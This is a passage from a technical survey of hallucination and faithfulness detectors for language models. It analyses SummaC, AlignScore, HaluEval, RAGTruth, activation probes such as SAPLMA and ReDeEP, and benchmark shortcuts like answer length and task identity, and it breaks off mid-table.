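### How SummaC splits a document

Early attempts to use entailment models on summaries went badly. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) cites one test in which an off-the-shelf model had an accuracy of 52%, barely better than guessing. Laban and colleagues blamed the length of the premise, because entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, while a news article can have 50 sentences. In their example, a model gave a 0.91 probability that a four-sentence article supported a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence.

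SummaC instead compares every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary. For the same example, the entailment probabilities were:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
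| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simple version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the strongest support from any article sentence, and averages these values. The result here is 0.67, or 0.985 without the third sentence. A second version turns each column into a histogram, which a small trained layer converts into a score, so that a single outlier has less effect.

Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six sets of labelled news summaries, tuning a separate threshold for each set. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. The simple version scored 72.1% and the trained one 74.4%. An entailment model that read the whole article at once scored 61.3%.

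Splitting doesn't explain all of this gain. With an entailment model trained only on MNLI, a standard dataset, splitting both texts into sentences raised the simple version's score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on a second dataset, the score was 72.1% with or without splitting.

Splitting also has a drawback, because one summary sentence can combine facts from several sentences of the source. The plain Moon summary puts the landing, the rocks and the return to orbit into one sentence, and no single sentence of the paragraph supports all three, so SummaC would probably give it a low score. The jumbled summary would probably do better, because each of its sentences comes from one sentence of the paragraph.

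### How AlignScore learns from seven tasks

AlignScore replaces the ordinary entailment model with one trained on a much wider range of data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes this data, which came from seven tasks: entailment, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase, sentence similarity, information retrieval and summarisation. AlignScore's developers converted the datasets into 4.7 million training examples, each with a context, a claim and a label for how well the two align. For question answering, the passage becomes the context, and the question and answer become a single statement, the claim.

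To score a long text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. Like SummaC, it keeps the best score for each output sentence and averages these scores. Its chunks are larger than SummaC's, so a single chunk is more likely to contain all the facts that an output sentence combines.

AlignScore had an average AUROC of 0.862 on the 11 datasets of *TRUE*, but Wang and colleagues found that it handled names and numbers poorly. When they changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a correct claim, its alignment score stayed at 0.97. When they removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in another correct claim, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.02. They trained a new version on about a tenth of the data, after cleaning it and adding examples with altered names and numbers. On a test of altered names, the new version had an AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.643 for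 AlignScore.

### How ChatGPT wrote the hallucinations in HaluEval

Several recent comparisons of these detectors use HaluEval, because it covers three tasks in one format. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took 10,000 examples each from HotpotQA (questions), OpenDialKG (dialogue) and CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries). Each example came with a source text and a correct output. They then had ChatGPT write a hallucinated counterpart:

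1. ChatGPT received the source, the correct output and instructions to write something plausible but wrong. The instructions described several kinds of error, with examples.
2. It did this twice, once with all the instructions in a single prompt and once with the instructions spread over a conversation.
3. ChatGPT then picked the more plausible of the two results.

The errors differ by task. In 8,330 of the 10,000 dialogue items, ChatGPT replaced a name or other entity with a similar one, such as Steven Spielberg for Christopher Nolan. In 5,102 of the question-answering items, the answer was too general or too specific. Such an answer is not necessarily false, so the labels on these items record whether it fits the question. The summary labels record faithfulness to the article, with 3,824 summaries that contradict it, 3,562 that contain invented content, and 2,614 that add details meant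 to be true but unsupported by it.

An output is labelled as hallucinated if ChatGPT was told to hallucinate it. These labels can be wrong even in the examples that ChatGPT was given to imitate. One article describes an abandoned chameleon that a dog walker found in Marl Park and that later had to be put down. The "hallucinated" summary says that a chameleon found in a Cardiff park was put down after its owners abandoned and neglected it. That is close to what the article reports. The article doesn't mention Cardiff, but the "right" summary does too.

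The two classes also have different writers, since the outputs without hallucinations come from the original datasets and ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated ones. Its instructions allowed a hallucinated answer to be about five words longer than the correct one. The extra words make little difference to a summary, but a correct answer in HotpotQA may be a single word.

### Four detectors and an ensemble on a laptop

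In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested four detectors that run on an ordinary laptop. For each task, they used 1,000 HaluEval items to set thresholds and 2,000 to test. One detector was an entailment model based on DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model for reading text. The other three measure how much the output resembles the source. ROUGE-L counts words that appear in both texts in the same order, semantic similarity compares numerical representations of the whole texts, and BERTScore compares them token by token. An ensemble took a weighted average of the entailment and semantic similarity scores.

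| AUROC | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Entailment model | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Ensemble | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

The ensemble was clearly the best on questions and dialogue. On summaries, its lead over the entailment model was too small to distinguish from chance. Faujdar and Kadvani chose the ensemble's weights separately for each task, so each column shows a slightly different detector. The entailment model supplied 40% of the score on questions, 90% on dialogue and 30% on summaries.

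F1 would have been misleading for the summaries. BERTScore had the highest F1 there, 0.658, but the worst AUROC. It flagged 99% of the hallucinated summaries and nearly all of those without hallucinations. Flagging every summary in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.67.

The results on questions are suspicious for another reason. HaluEval's hallucinated outputs tend to overlap more with the source than its sound ones do, the opposite of what one would expect. Faujdar and Kadvani therefore treated resemblance to the source as a sign of hallucination, and with that rule, counting shared words alone gave an AUROC of 0.817.

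The likely explanation is length. ROUGE-L is an F1 score for shared words, so a very short answer scores low against a long passage, even if it is correct. If a 60-word passage contains the correct one-word answer, that answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/60, for a score of 0.03. A false six-word answer that shares four words with the passage scores higher, at 0.12, with a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 4/60.

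Other studies have found the same pattern. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers are longer in HaluEval and several other datasets, and that simple length statistics often detect them as well as more sophisticated methods. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0 in a set of 15,443 pairs of answers about financial documents. Some models may really write longer answers when they lack the information, which would make length a fair clue, but a detector that relies on it will miss short, confident errors.

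### What truncation hides

The poor results on summaries had a simpler cause. To save time, Faujdar and Kadvani gave the entailment model only the first 800 characters of each source. The median news article in the test has 3,458 characters, so this cut about three quarters of a typical article.

If the model received only the first sentence of the Moon paragraph, it would have information about the landing but not the walk. A summary giving the walk's length as two and a half hours would then look as unsupported as one giving it as ten. A new threshold might fix the false alarms that truncation causes, but it would not restore the information the model needs to rank the two summaries.

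Faujdar and Kadvani tested this by changing only how much of the article the model read at once:

| Characters of the article | AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.507 |
| 800 | 0.567 |
| 1,600 | 0.629 |
| 3,200 | 0.577 |

Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters added about 6 points. Doubling it again lost most of that gain, because a 3,200-character premise usually exceeds the model's configured maximum of 512 tokens. The model can still process such a text, but less accurately.

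They then used SummaC's approach, splitting each article into 800-character chunks, comparing every summary sentence with every chunk, and averaging the highest support score for each sentence. This raised the AUROC to 0.683, almost 12 points above the original figure, but took about twenty times as many calls to the model. At the speed they measured, checking 2,000 summaries would take about three hours instead of nine minutes.

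Scoring a summary by its worst-supported sentence instead of the average gave only 0.633. This is a little surprising, since one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful. But with this method, a single wrong verdict on a sound sentence can give a good summary a low score.

Wang and colleagues tested AlignScore on all of HaluEval's summaries and got an AUROC of 0.731. Their own version reached 0.749, the same as the ensemble's score on dialogue. Much of the apparent gap between summaries and the other tasks therefore came from how the laptop detectors processed the articles.

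### Fine-tuning on HaluEval and removing the source

A detector trained on HaluEval does far better. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a DeBERTa model of the same size on 21,000 HaluEval items and tested it on 4,500 others. Its AUROC was 0.996 on questions, 0.988 on summaries and 0.944 on dialogue. A similar model without this training had an AUROC of 0.650 on the three tasks mixed together.

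Chundru and Biswas tested whether the detector compared outputs with their sources by removing the sources from the test items and running the same trained model again.

| F1 | With the source | Without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The F1 of 0.96 for summaries is probably slightly too high. The paper also reports an accuracy of 0.94 for them, and at that accuracy F1 can be at most 0.943 on a balanced test. The difference is too small to change the pattern.

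On the question task, the detector scores 0.96 without the passage, so it hardly needs to check answers against it. This suggests that the model is not doing the "genuine entailment reasoning" that Chundru and Biswas credit it with there. They suggest that the false answers contain implausible names and numbers, and some probably do, but length or ChatGPT's phrasing could explain the score equally well. This test can't distinguish between these explanations. Whichever is right, a high score on HaluEval's questions is weak evidence that a detector can judge faithfulness.

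The evidence for summaries is better. Without the article, F1 fell to 0.73, not far above the 0.67 that comes from flagging everything, so the model clearly uses the article. But it might use the article to recognise who wrote a summary instead of checking its accuracy. Journalists wrote the sound summaries and ChatGPT the hallucinated ones, and a model could learn how closely each tends to follow an article's wording. Part of the drop may also only reflect unfamiliar input, since the model was not trained on items without a source. Training a second detector without sources would show more directly how well a model can do from the summaries alone.

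Chundru and Biswas also tested the detector, without retraining it, on SciFact, which pairs claims about biomedical research with abstracts that support or contradict them. On 106 of these pairs, the AUROC was 0.515, which is no better than guessing. The accuracy was 0.349 and the F1 was 0.517. A detector that flagged every claim would get the same accuracy and F1 if 37 of the 106 claims were false.

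HaluEval and SciFact differ in both writers and subject matter, so the failure can't be attributed to cues alone. A different model, pretrained on biomedical papers and then fine-tuned on 484 SciFact pairs, reached 0.808. With the same fine-tuning, DeBERTa reached 0.582, or 0.610 if it was trained on HaluEval first. With so few test pairs, the gain from 0.582 to 0.610 could easily be chance. Training the detector on 21,000 HaluEval items was of little use on SciFact.

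### HHEM and KnowHalu

HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) is a small classifier from Vectara that scores how well one text supports another. KnowHalu is a much slower method that uses a language model at several stages. As *KnowHalu* (2024) explains, the method first looks for answers that may be true but don't address the question. It tries to extract the specific thing the question asks for, and flags the answer if there is nothing to extract. It then breaks the remaining answers into smaller queries, retrieves evidence for each and has a language model judge the result.

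*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) compared the two methods on HaluEval's questions and summaries. "Caught" is recall, the share of hallucinated outputs that a method flagged, and "passed" is the share of sound outputs that it did not flag.

| Method | Questions: caught | Questions: passed | Questions: accuracy | Summaries: caught | Summaries: passed | Summaries: accuracy |
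|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowHalu, evidence as plain text | 69.5% | 84.2% | 76.9% | 68.6% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| HHEM | 67.2% | 86.6% | 76.9% | 32.2% | 79.4% | 55.8% |
| HHEM with KnowHalu's first check | 78.9% | 85.5% | 82.2% | – | – | – |
| HHEM with KnowHalu's retrieval | 54.1% | 93.3% | 73.7% | 54.4% | 69.0% | 61.7% |

On question answering, HHEM matched KnowHalu's accuracy with ten minutes of computation, while KnowHalu needed eleven hours. Adding KnowHalu's first check helped a great deal, probably because about half of HaluEval's wrong answers are too general or too specific. But that check doesn't use the source, so the improvement has little to do with faithfulness.

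On summaries, HHEM caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues explain that HHEM gives each summary a single score, which one false sentence among several true ones barely lowers. When they checked summaries in segments, HHEM caught more than half of the hallucinations but also flagged more accurate summaries. They don't report AUROC, so part of the problem could be a threshold that suits short answers better than summaries.

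### Sources as long as a novel

Splitting a source into chunks works less well when the source is very long. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, used book chapters that averaged 5,101 tokens, with summaries of about 505 tokens. GPT-4o added an invented sentence to some summaries and reversed the meaning of a sentence in others. Of the summaries AlignScore flagged, 50% contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of all the summaries, so its flags were no better than random.

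Two features of its scoring probably contribute. In a 20-sentence summary, one false sentence can lower the average by at most 0.05. And the more chunks there are, the more likely one will seem to support a false sentence. Liu and colleagues replaced these fixed rules with a model trained to combine the chunks, which had a balanced accuracy of 67%, compared with 57% for a prompted GPT-4o-mini. Since they trained it on the same kind of planted errors, it may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's sentences.

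*LongNovel* (2026) uses much longer passages, of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, from Chinese and English books. Some of its 600 test summaries contain errors that language models made on their own, and others are human-written summaries into which models inserted errors. Two people revised the test set.

| Balanced accuracy | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.500 | 0.392 | 0.420 | 0.310 |
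| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.720 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

MiniCheck-7B, a model built to check claims against documents, performed very poorly at every length. Scores can fall far below 0.5 because *LongNovel* counts a missing or invalid verdict as an error. The paper describes a general decline as sources get longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash didn't decline. There are only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths, so differences of a few points mean little.

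Fine-tuning helped Qwen3-32B, but the gain depended on the training data. Training only on the dataset's summaries without planted errors raised the model's score at 16,000 tokens from 0.590 to 0.605. Adding summaries with planted errors raised it to 0.775. Since the test also contains planted errors, some of that gain may not carry over to mistakes models make on their own.

*LongNovel* also tried checking summaries in small segments, each against the most relevant part of the book, and rejecting a summary if any segment failed. At 64,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score slightly, from 0.810 to 0.830, but cut DeepSeek-v3's from 0.680 to 0.510. Under this rule, a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of sound segments would reject about 64% of sound 50-segment summaries. To limit this, the method rechecks failed segments against the full text, but that helps only if the judge handles the full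 text well.

Detection also depends on the type of error. GPT-5.2 found 83% of the errors in numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. A wrong number usually conflicts with one passage, while the order of two events may depend on passages several chapters apart. A detector that processes one chunk at a time may never compare those passages.

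## Reading a model's internal states on RAGTruth

Many white-box detectors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers that represent each token at each layer. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token.

### How SAPLMA separates true statements from false ones

Many later studies compare their methods with SAPLMA, a probe from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They built it in four steps:

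1. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Most came from tables. For example, one true statement gives hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and its false partner takes the number 34 from another row.
2. They had a language model read each statement and recorded its activations for the last token at one layer.
3. They trained a small neural network to predict from these activations whether the statement was true.
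4. They tested the network on a topic that they had left out of its training.

With the best layer, average accuracy was 83% for LLaMA-2 7B and 71% for the older OPT-6.7B. Guessing would give 50%. Prompting OPT-6.7B with a few solved examples to judge the statements gave only 54%, so its activations contained information that its answers didn't reveal.

The probe did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.76, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 64%. Azaria and Mitchell noticed that the probe rated about 70% of the sentences as true, although fewer than half were. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold of about 0.88. Accuracy on the rest rose to 71%, so part of the loss came from the original threshold being too low.

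SAPLMA in its original form classifies statements as factually true or false. Its training statements have no source text, so the probe would probably accept Neil Armstrong's name in a summary of the Moon paragraph, even if the paragraph doesn't mention him. To detect unfaithful text, researchers have to train the same kind of classifier on outputs that someone has checked against a source.

### How ReDeEP weighs the source against stored knowledge

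Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) designed the *ReDeEP* detector specifically for models that write from a supplied text. Such a model can draw on the text or on what it learned in training. They theorise that it hallucinates when it relies too little on the text and too much on its training, so ReDeEP measures its use of each separately.

The *external context score* measures use of the source. It relies on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. For each head, ReDeEP takes the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final-layer activations into one list, e. It then computes the cosine similarity between e and the activations x of the token that the model is writing:

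E = (e · x) / (|e| × |x|)

The score is high if the new token resembles, in the model's own representation, the part of the source that the head attended to.

The *parametric knowledge score*, P, measures how much the model uses stored knowledge. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, and earlier research suggests that these blocks store facts from training. ReDeEP converts the activations just before and just after a block into probabilities for the next token. P is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ more.

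A token's hallucination score combines the two measures over a selected set of blocks and heads:

H = α × (sum of P over the blocks) − β × (sum of E over the heads)

The score for the whole output is the average of its tokens' scores. Suppose ReDeEP uses one block and one head, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and a model is summarising the Moon paragraph. For "Sunday", which is in the paragraph, E might be 0.8 and P 0.1, so H is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. For "Armstrong", which comes from the model's training, E might be 0.2 and P 0.5, so H is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. In principle, ReDeEP can therefore flag a true but unsupported name that SAPLMA would not.

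Sun and colleagues found some support for the theory in LLaMA-2 7B. Of its 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had a higher average context score on outputs without hallucinations than on outputs with them. In 77.5% of the hallucinated cases they examined, the heads had attended to the right part of the source, which suggests the model usually lost the information at a later stage.

ReDeEP has no neural network to train, but its users must choose the number of heads and blocks and the value of β. Sun and colleagues chose them separately for each model and dataset. For Llama-3 8B, they used 3 heads and 30 blocks on RAGTruth, but only one of each on Dolly, a smaller dataset of summaries, questions and information extraction. Thirty blocks is nearly the whole model, which is a little odd given the theory that hallucinations come from blocks in the later layers. A second version of ReDeEP compares chunks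 of text instead of single tokens.

### RAGTruth's tasks and labels

Comparisons on RAGTruth have often included both methods. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 prompts to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of LLaMA-2. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and a model writes from them.

| Task | What the model received | Outputs | Share hallucinated |
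|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | An everyday question and three retrieved passages | 5,934 | 29.1% |
| Data-to-text | A restaurant or bar's Yelp record, with up to three reviews | 6,198 | 68.6% |
| Summaries | A news article | 5,658 | 29.8% |

Unlike HaluEval, RAGTruth contains mistakes that the models made without being asked to. Two people read each output and marked every passage that the source contradicted or didn't support. They agreed on whether an output contained any hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on 78.8% of the marked passages. A third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably.

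RAGTruth's labels record whether a response is faithful to the source documents. Niu and colleagues count information that the documents don't contain as a hallucination even when it may be true, reasoning that operators of retrieval-augmented systems usually tell the model to stay within the documents. They tag these additions separately so that other researchers can exclude them.

Data-to-text writing has by far the most hallucinations, partly because models misread the records, which are in a structured format called JSON. In one example, the record for an Indian restaurant in Santa Barbara shows that it has no WiFi, but LLaMA-2 7B wrote that it offers free WiFi. The annotators also count it as a hallucination if a model treats an empty field as a "no".

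Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA-2 13B model as a detector. Its F1 was 88.1 on data-to-text, 68.2 on questions and 59.1 on summaries. Its overall F1 was 78.7, even though its recall on summaries was only 54.9%.

### A rule that never reads an answer

Sun and colleagues reported only scores pooled across RAGTruth's three tasks. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) reran the token version of ReDeEP and separated the tasks.

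| AUROC of ReDeEP | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

For every model, the pooled score is higher than the score on any single task. With LLaMA-2 7B, ReDeEP did worse than guessing on data-to-text, but its pooled score seemed respectable.

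Dubanowska and colleagues then tried a rule that flags every data-to-text output and nothing else. The rule ignores the content of the answers, so it can't distinguish good ones from bad ones. Its pooled AUROC was 0.71 for LLaMA-2 7B and 0.81 for LLaMA-2 13B, almost as high as ReDeEP's. On the 7B model, it matched SAPLMA (0.70) and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy (0.71).

The rule works because the tasks have such different hallucination rates. For LLaMA-2 7B, the rates over the whole dataset are 0.86 for data-to-text, 0.52 for questions and 0.46 for summaries. With 100 outputs per task, the counts are:

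| | Hallucinated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text (all flagged) | 86 | 14 |
| Questions (none flagged) | 52 | 48 |
| Summaries (none flagged) | 46 | 54 |
| Total | 184 | 116 |

The rule catches 86 of the 184 hallucinated outputs, a true-positive rate of 0.47. It wrongly flags 14 of the 116 sound ones, a false-positive rate of 0.12. A detector that gives only yes or no produces many ties, each of which counts as half a pair, and its AUROC works out as:

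AUROC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.47 − 0.12) / 2 ≈ 0.67

The measured figure of 0.71 is higher because hallucination rates differ more between tasks in the test set. They are 0.82 for data-to-text, 0.35 for questions and 0.34 for summaries, with 150 outputs per task. The rule flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated outputs and 27 of the 224 sound ones, which gives 0.712.

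The same counts explain how a detector can be poor on every task and still have a good pooled score. In this test set, 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares combine outputs from two different tasks. The share of pairs that each method puts in the right order follows from the published scores, with ties counted as half:

| LLaMA-2 7B | Same task | Different tasks | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 55% | 80% | 73% |
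| The rule | 50% | 79% | 71% |

Only the first column matters to an operator who wants to know which summaries to distrust. Nearly all of ReDeEP's success is in the second column, where a detector can do well just by giving higher scores to data-to-text outputs.

ReDeEP may be responding to the task. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe on LLaMA-2 7B's activations to recognise prompts that contain JSON, and it had an AUROC of 1.0. This shows that the information is available in the model, but not that ReDeEP uses it. It could plausibly enter through the choice of settings, because researchers who pick heads and blocks by their pooled score will favour those whose values happen to differ between tasks. The finding about 1,006 of 1,024 heads has the same weakness, because Sun and colleagues also computed those averages over all three tasks together.

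The theory behind ReDeEP could still be right. With LLaMA-2 13B, ReDeEP scored 0.67 on data-to-text and 0.65 on questions, both modestly better than guessing. Its score of 0.40 with the smaller model is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because that test includes only 27 sound outputs, too few to distinguish 0.40 from 0.50 with confidence. Dubanowska and colleagues give no breakdown by task for the chunk version, which had a slightly higher pooled score of 0.75.

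Simple probes did at least as well on LLaMA-2 7B. A logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on data-to-text and 0.64 on summaries. These scores are for the best layer, so they may be slightly too high. No method scored highest in every case. With Llama-3 8B, the same kind of probe scored 0.88 on questions but about 0.5 on the other two tasks.

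### Moving the detectors to another task

Some benchmarks, such as *OpenHalDet*, refit probes on each dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues instead kept the trained classifiers fixed and tested them on tasks that they hadn't trained on. These are the AUROCs for SAPLMA with LLaMA-2 7B:

| | Trained on questions | Trained on data-to-text | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on questions | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
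| Tested on data-to-text | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Tested on summaries | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The paper concludes that the detectors are close to random outside their training data. But SAPLMA was also close to random on the task it trained on. Its average AUROC was 0.56 on the same task and 0.55 on a different one, so its performance had little room to fall. This is evidence that the probe was weak, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a good probe would transfer.

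Some of the paper's AUROC figures also seem to come from yes-or-no verdicts rather than scores. These include the figures for logistic regression and for a classifier that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. When trained on one task and tested on another, the sparse autoencoder classifier usually flagged every output, and the paper gives its AUROC as exactly 0.5. The formula for a yes-or-no detector gives that value when the true and false positive rates are both 1. A detector could therefore have ranked the outputs fairly well and still scored 0.5 because its threshold was wrong for the new task. SAPLMA's figures don't have this flaw, since it scored 0.59 on data-to-text even when it flagged every output.

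The SQuAD tests are better evidence of a failure to transfer. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, so it is similar to RAGTruth's question task.

| AUROC on SQuAD | LLaMA-2 7B: fitted on SQuAD | LLaMA-2 7B: fitted on RAGTruth | Llama-3 8B: fitted on SQuAD | Llama-3 8B: fitted on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
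| ReDeEP | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The first two detectors clearly worked on SQuAD, but not when they were trained on RAGTruth. (A random forest is a classifier that combines many decision trees.) ReDeEP scored the same on SQuAD with either dataset's settings, so transfer doesn't explain its poor performance there. Classifiers trained on SQuAD scored between 0.45 and 0.54 on RAGTruth's pooled test set.

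These datasets also differ in how they were labelled. People labelled RAGTruth by checking outputs against the source text. For SQuAD, LLaMA-3 70B judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. An answer that the passage supports but that doesn't match the reference could count as sound under RAGTruth's method and hallucinated under SQuAD's, so some of the drop may come from the labels.

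Dubanowska and colleagues also swapped ReDeEP's settings between RAGTruth and Dolly, using Llama-3 8B.

| AUROC of ReDeEP | Settings from RAGTruth | Settings from Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tested on Dolly | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The wrong settings reduced ReDeEP to chance performance on Dolly. They seem to have lowered its RAGTruth score only slightly, but that score is pooled across tasks, and the rule that flags every data-to-text output scores between 0.71 and 0.73 for this model. ReDeEP could therefore have lost most of its ability to judge individual answers without a large drop in the pooled score.

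### Guidelines for testing probes

Dubanowska and colleagues don't blame RAGTruth, since its creators reported each task separately. They ask researchers who follow to do the same, and to start from a precise definition of hallucination. They make five further recommendations:

- Compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the training data, such as the task.
- Compare it with simple linear probes.
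- Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another. This applies to methods like ReDeEP too, because they depend on settings chosen for each dataset.
- Check that its verdicts obey logic. If it rates a statement as true, it should rate the negation as false.
- Have it mark the incorrect part of an answer. RAGTruth's labels make this possible to score.

The fourth recommendation comes from Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier work on SAPLMA. When they added negations to the test statements, SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance, so the probe had learned something narrower than truth. The fifth would also show whether a detector only recognises the task, because identifying a text as a restaurant description doesn't help to find the sentence about WiFi.

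They also suggest setting aside a general detector for now and looking for specific faults, such as a model lacking information about a person it has named. This seems sensible for research on how models work, but it is less useful to an operator who needs to screen whole summaries, where several kinds of fault can occur together.

### Stronger probes

According to the study, its results don't prove that transfer is impossible, and a narrower definition of hallucination might give better results. Its models were also small. The study's own probes ran on LLaMA-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, and the largest model in its ReDeEP tests had 13 billion parameters. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) compared detectors on models of up to 405 billion parameters. It found that probes could match sampling methods that use much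 more compute. The probes also worked on text from models other than the ones they had trained on, but this shows transfer between models, not between tasks.

More training data may help. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe on 15,090 RAGTruth outputs from all six models, about six times as many as any one model produced. A separate language model, the reader, processes the source and the finished output, and the probe uses the reader's activations, averaged over the output. The method therefore also works on text from models whose internal states are private. Across four readers, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.88 on data-to-text, 0.86 to 0.87 on question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 on summarisation.

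Each task's score still mixes outputs from six writers with very different error rates. On data-to-text, 27% of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's outputs contain hallucinations, compared with 89% for the other four models. By the same calculation as before, a rule that flags everything from those four would have an AUROC of about 0.82 on this task. Rathmayr and colleagues checked for dependence on the writer by leaving one out of the training data, and they estimate that this lowers the score by about 0.02. A stricter test would compare only outputs from one writer on one task.

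A better choice of features may help too. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, selected the sparse-autoencoder features that were most informative about RAGTruth's labels and trained a simple classifier on them. With LLaMA-2 7B, the classifier's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the chunk version of ReDeEP. Both figures are pooled across tasks, so some of the gain could come from telling the tasks apart. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) proposes a score designed to transfer better between subject areas. The score measures how sharply a model's uncertainty fluctuates when a conversation continues after the first answer.

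## Detectors and tests built for many tasks

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (ICLR 2026) introduces SpikeScore, which applies SAPLMA, a probe that transfers poorly, to a whole conversation instead of a single answer. The researchers had noticed that models often contradict themselves in the turns after a wrong answer. In one example, a model is asked how many cookies each of two guests gets if they share 14 equally. It answers five, corrects this to seven at turn 11, and goes back to five at turn 12.

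### How SpikeScore works

1. The model answers the question.
2. A script continues the conversation with prompts that suit any topic, until there are 20 answers in all. It starts with mild prompts, such as "Great! Continue.", and moves on to more demanding ones, such as requests to find flaws in the reasoning.
3. SAPLMA gives each answer a probability of hallucination, S₁ to S₂₀, based on the model's activations at the end of that answer.
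4. The program finds the sharpest bend in the sequence.

SpikeScore = the largest value of |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|, for k from 2 to 19

If three scores in a row are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the bend is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2, and the maximum is 2. A steady climb from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 has a bend of 0.

SpikeScore therefore ignores the general level of SAPLMA's scores. This should help with transfer, because a probe whose scores are all 0.2 too high on a new task still produces the same bends. But 20 scores of 0.9 also give a SpikeScore of 0, so the method would probably miss an error that the model repeats steadily.

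### Results on unfamiliar questions

The researchers used six datasets: trivia, common-sense questions, multilingual reading comprehension, conversational questions about a passage (CoQA), competition mathematics and arithmetic word problems. None of them involves summarisation. GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with a reference, so the labels mostly record factual correctness. The researchers trained SAPLMA on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other five. The table gives the average AUROC over all six choices of training dataset.

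| | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
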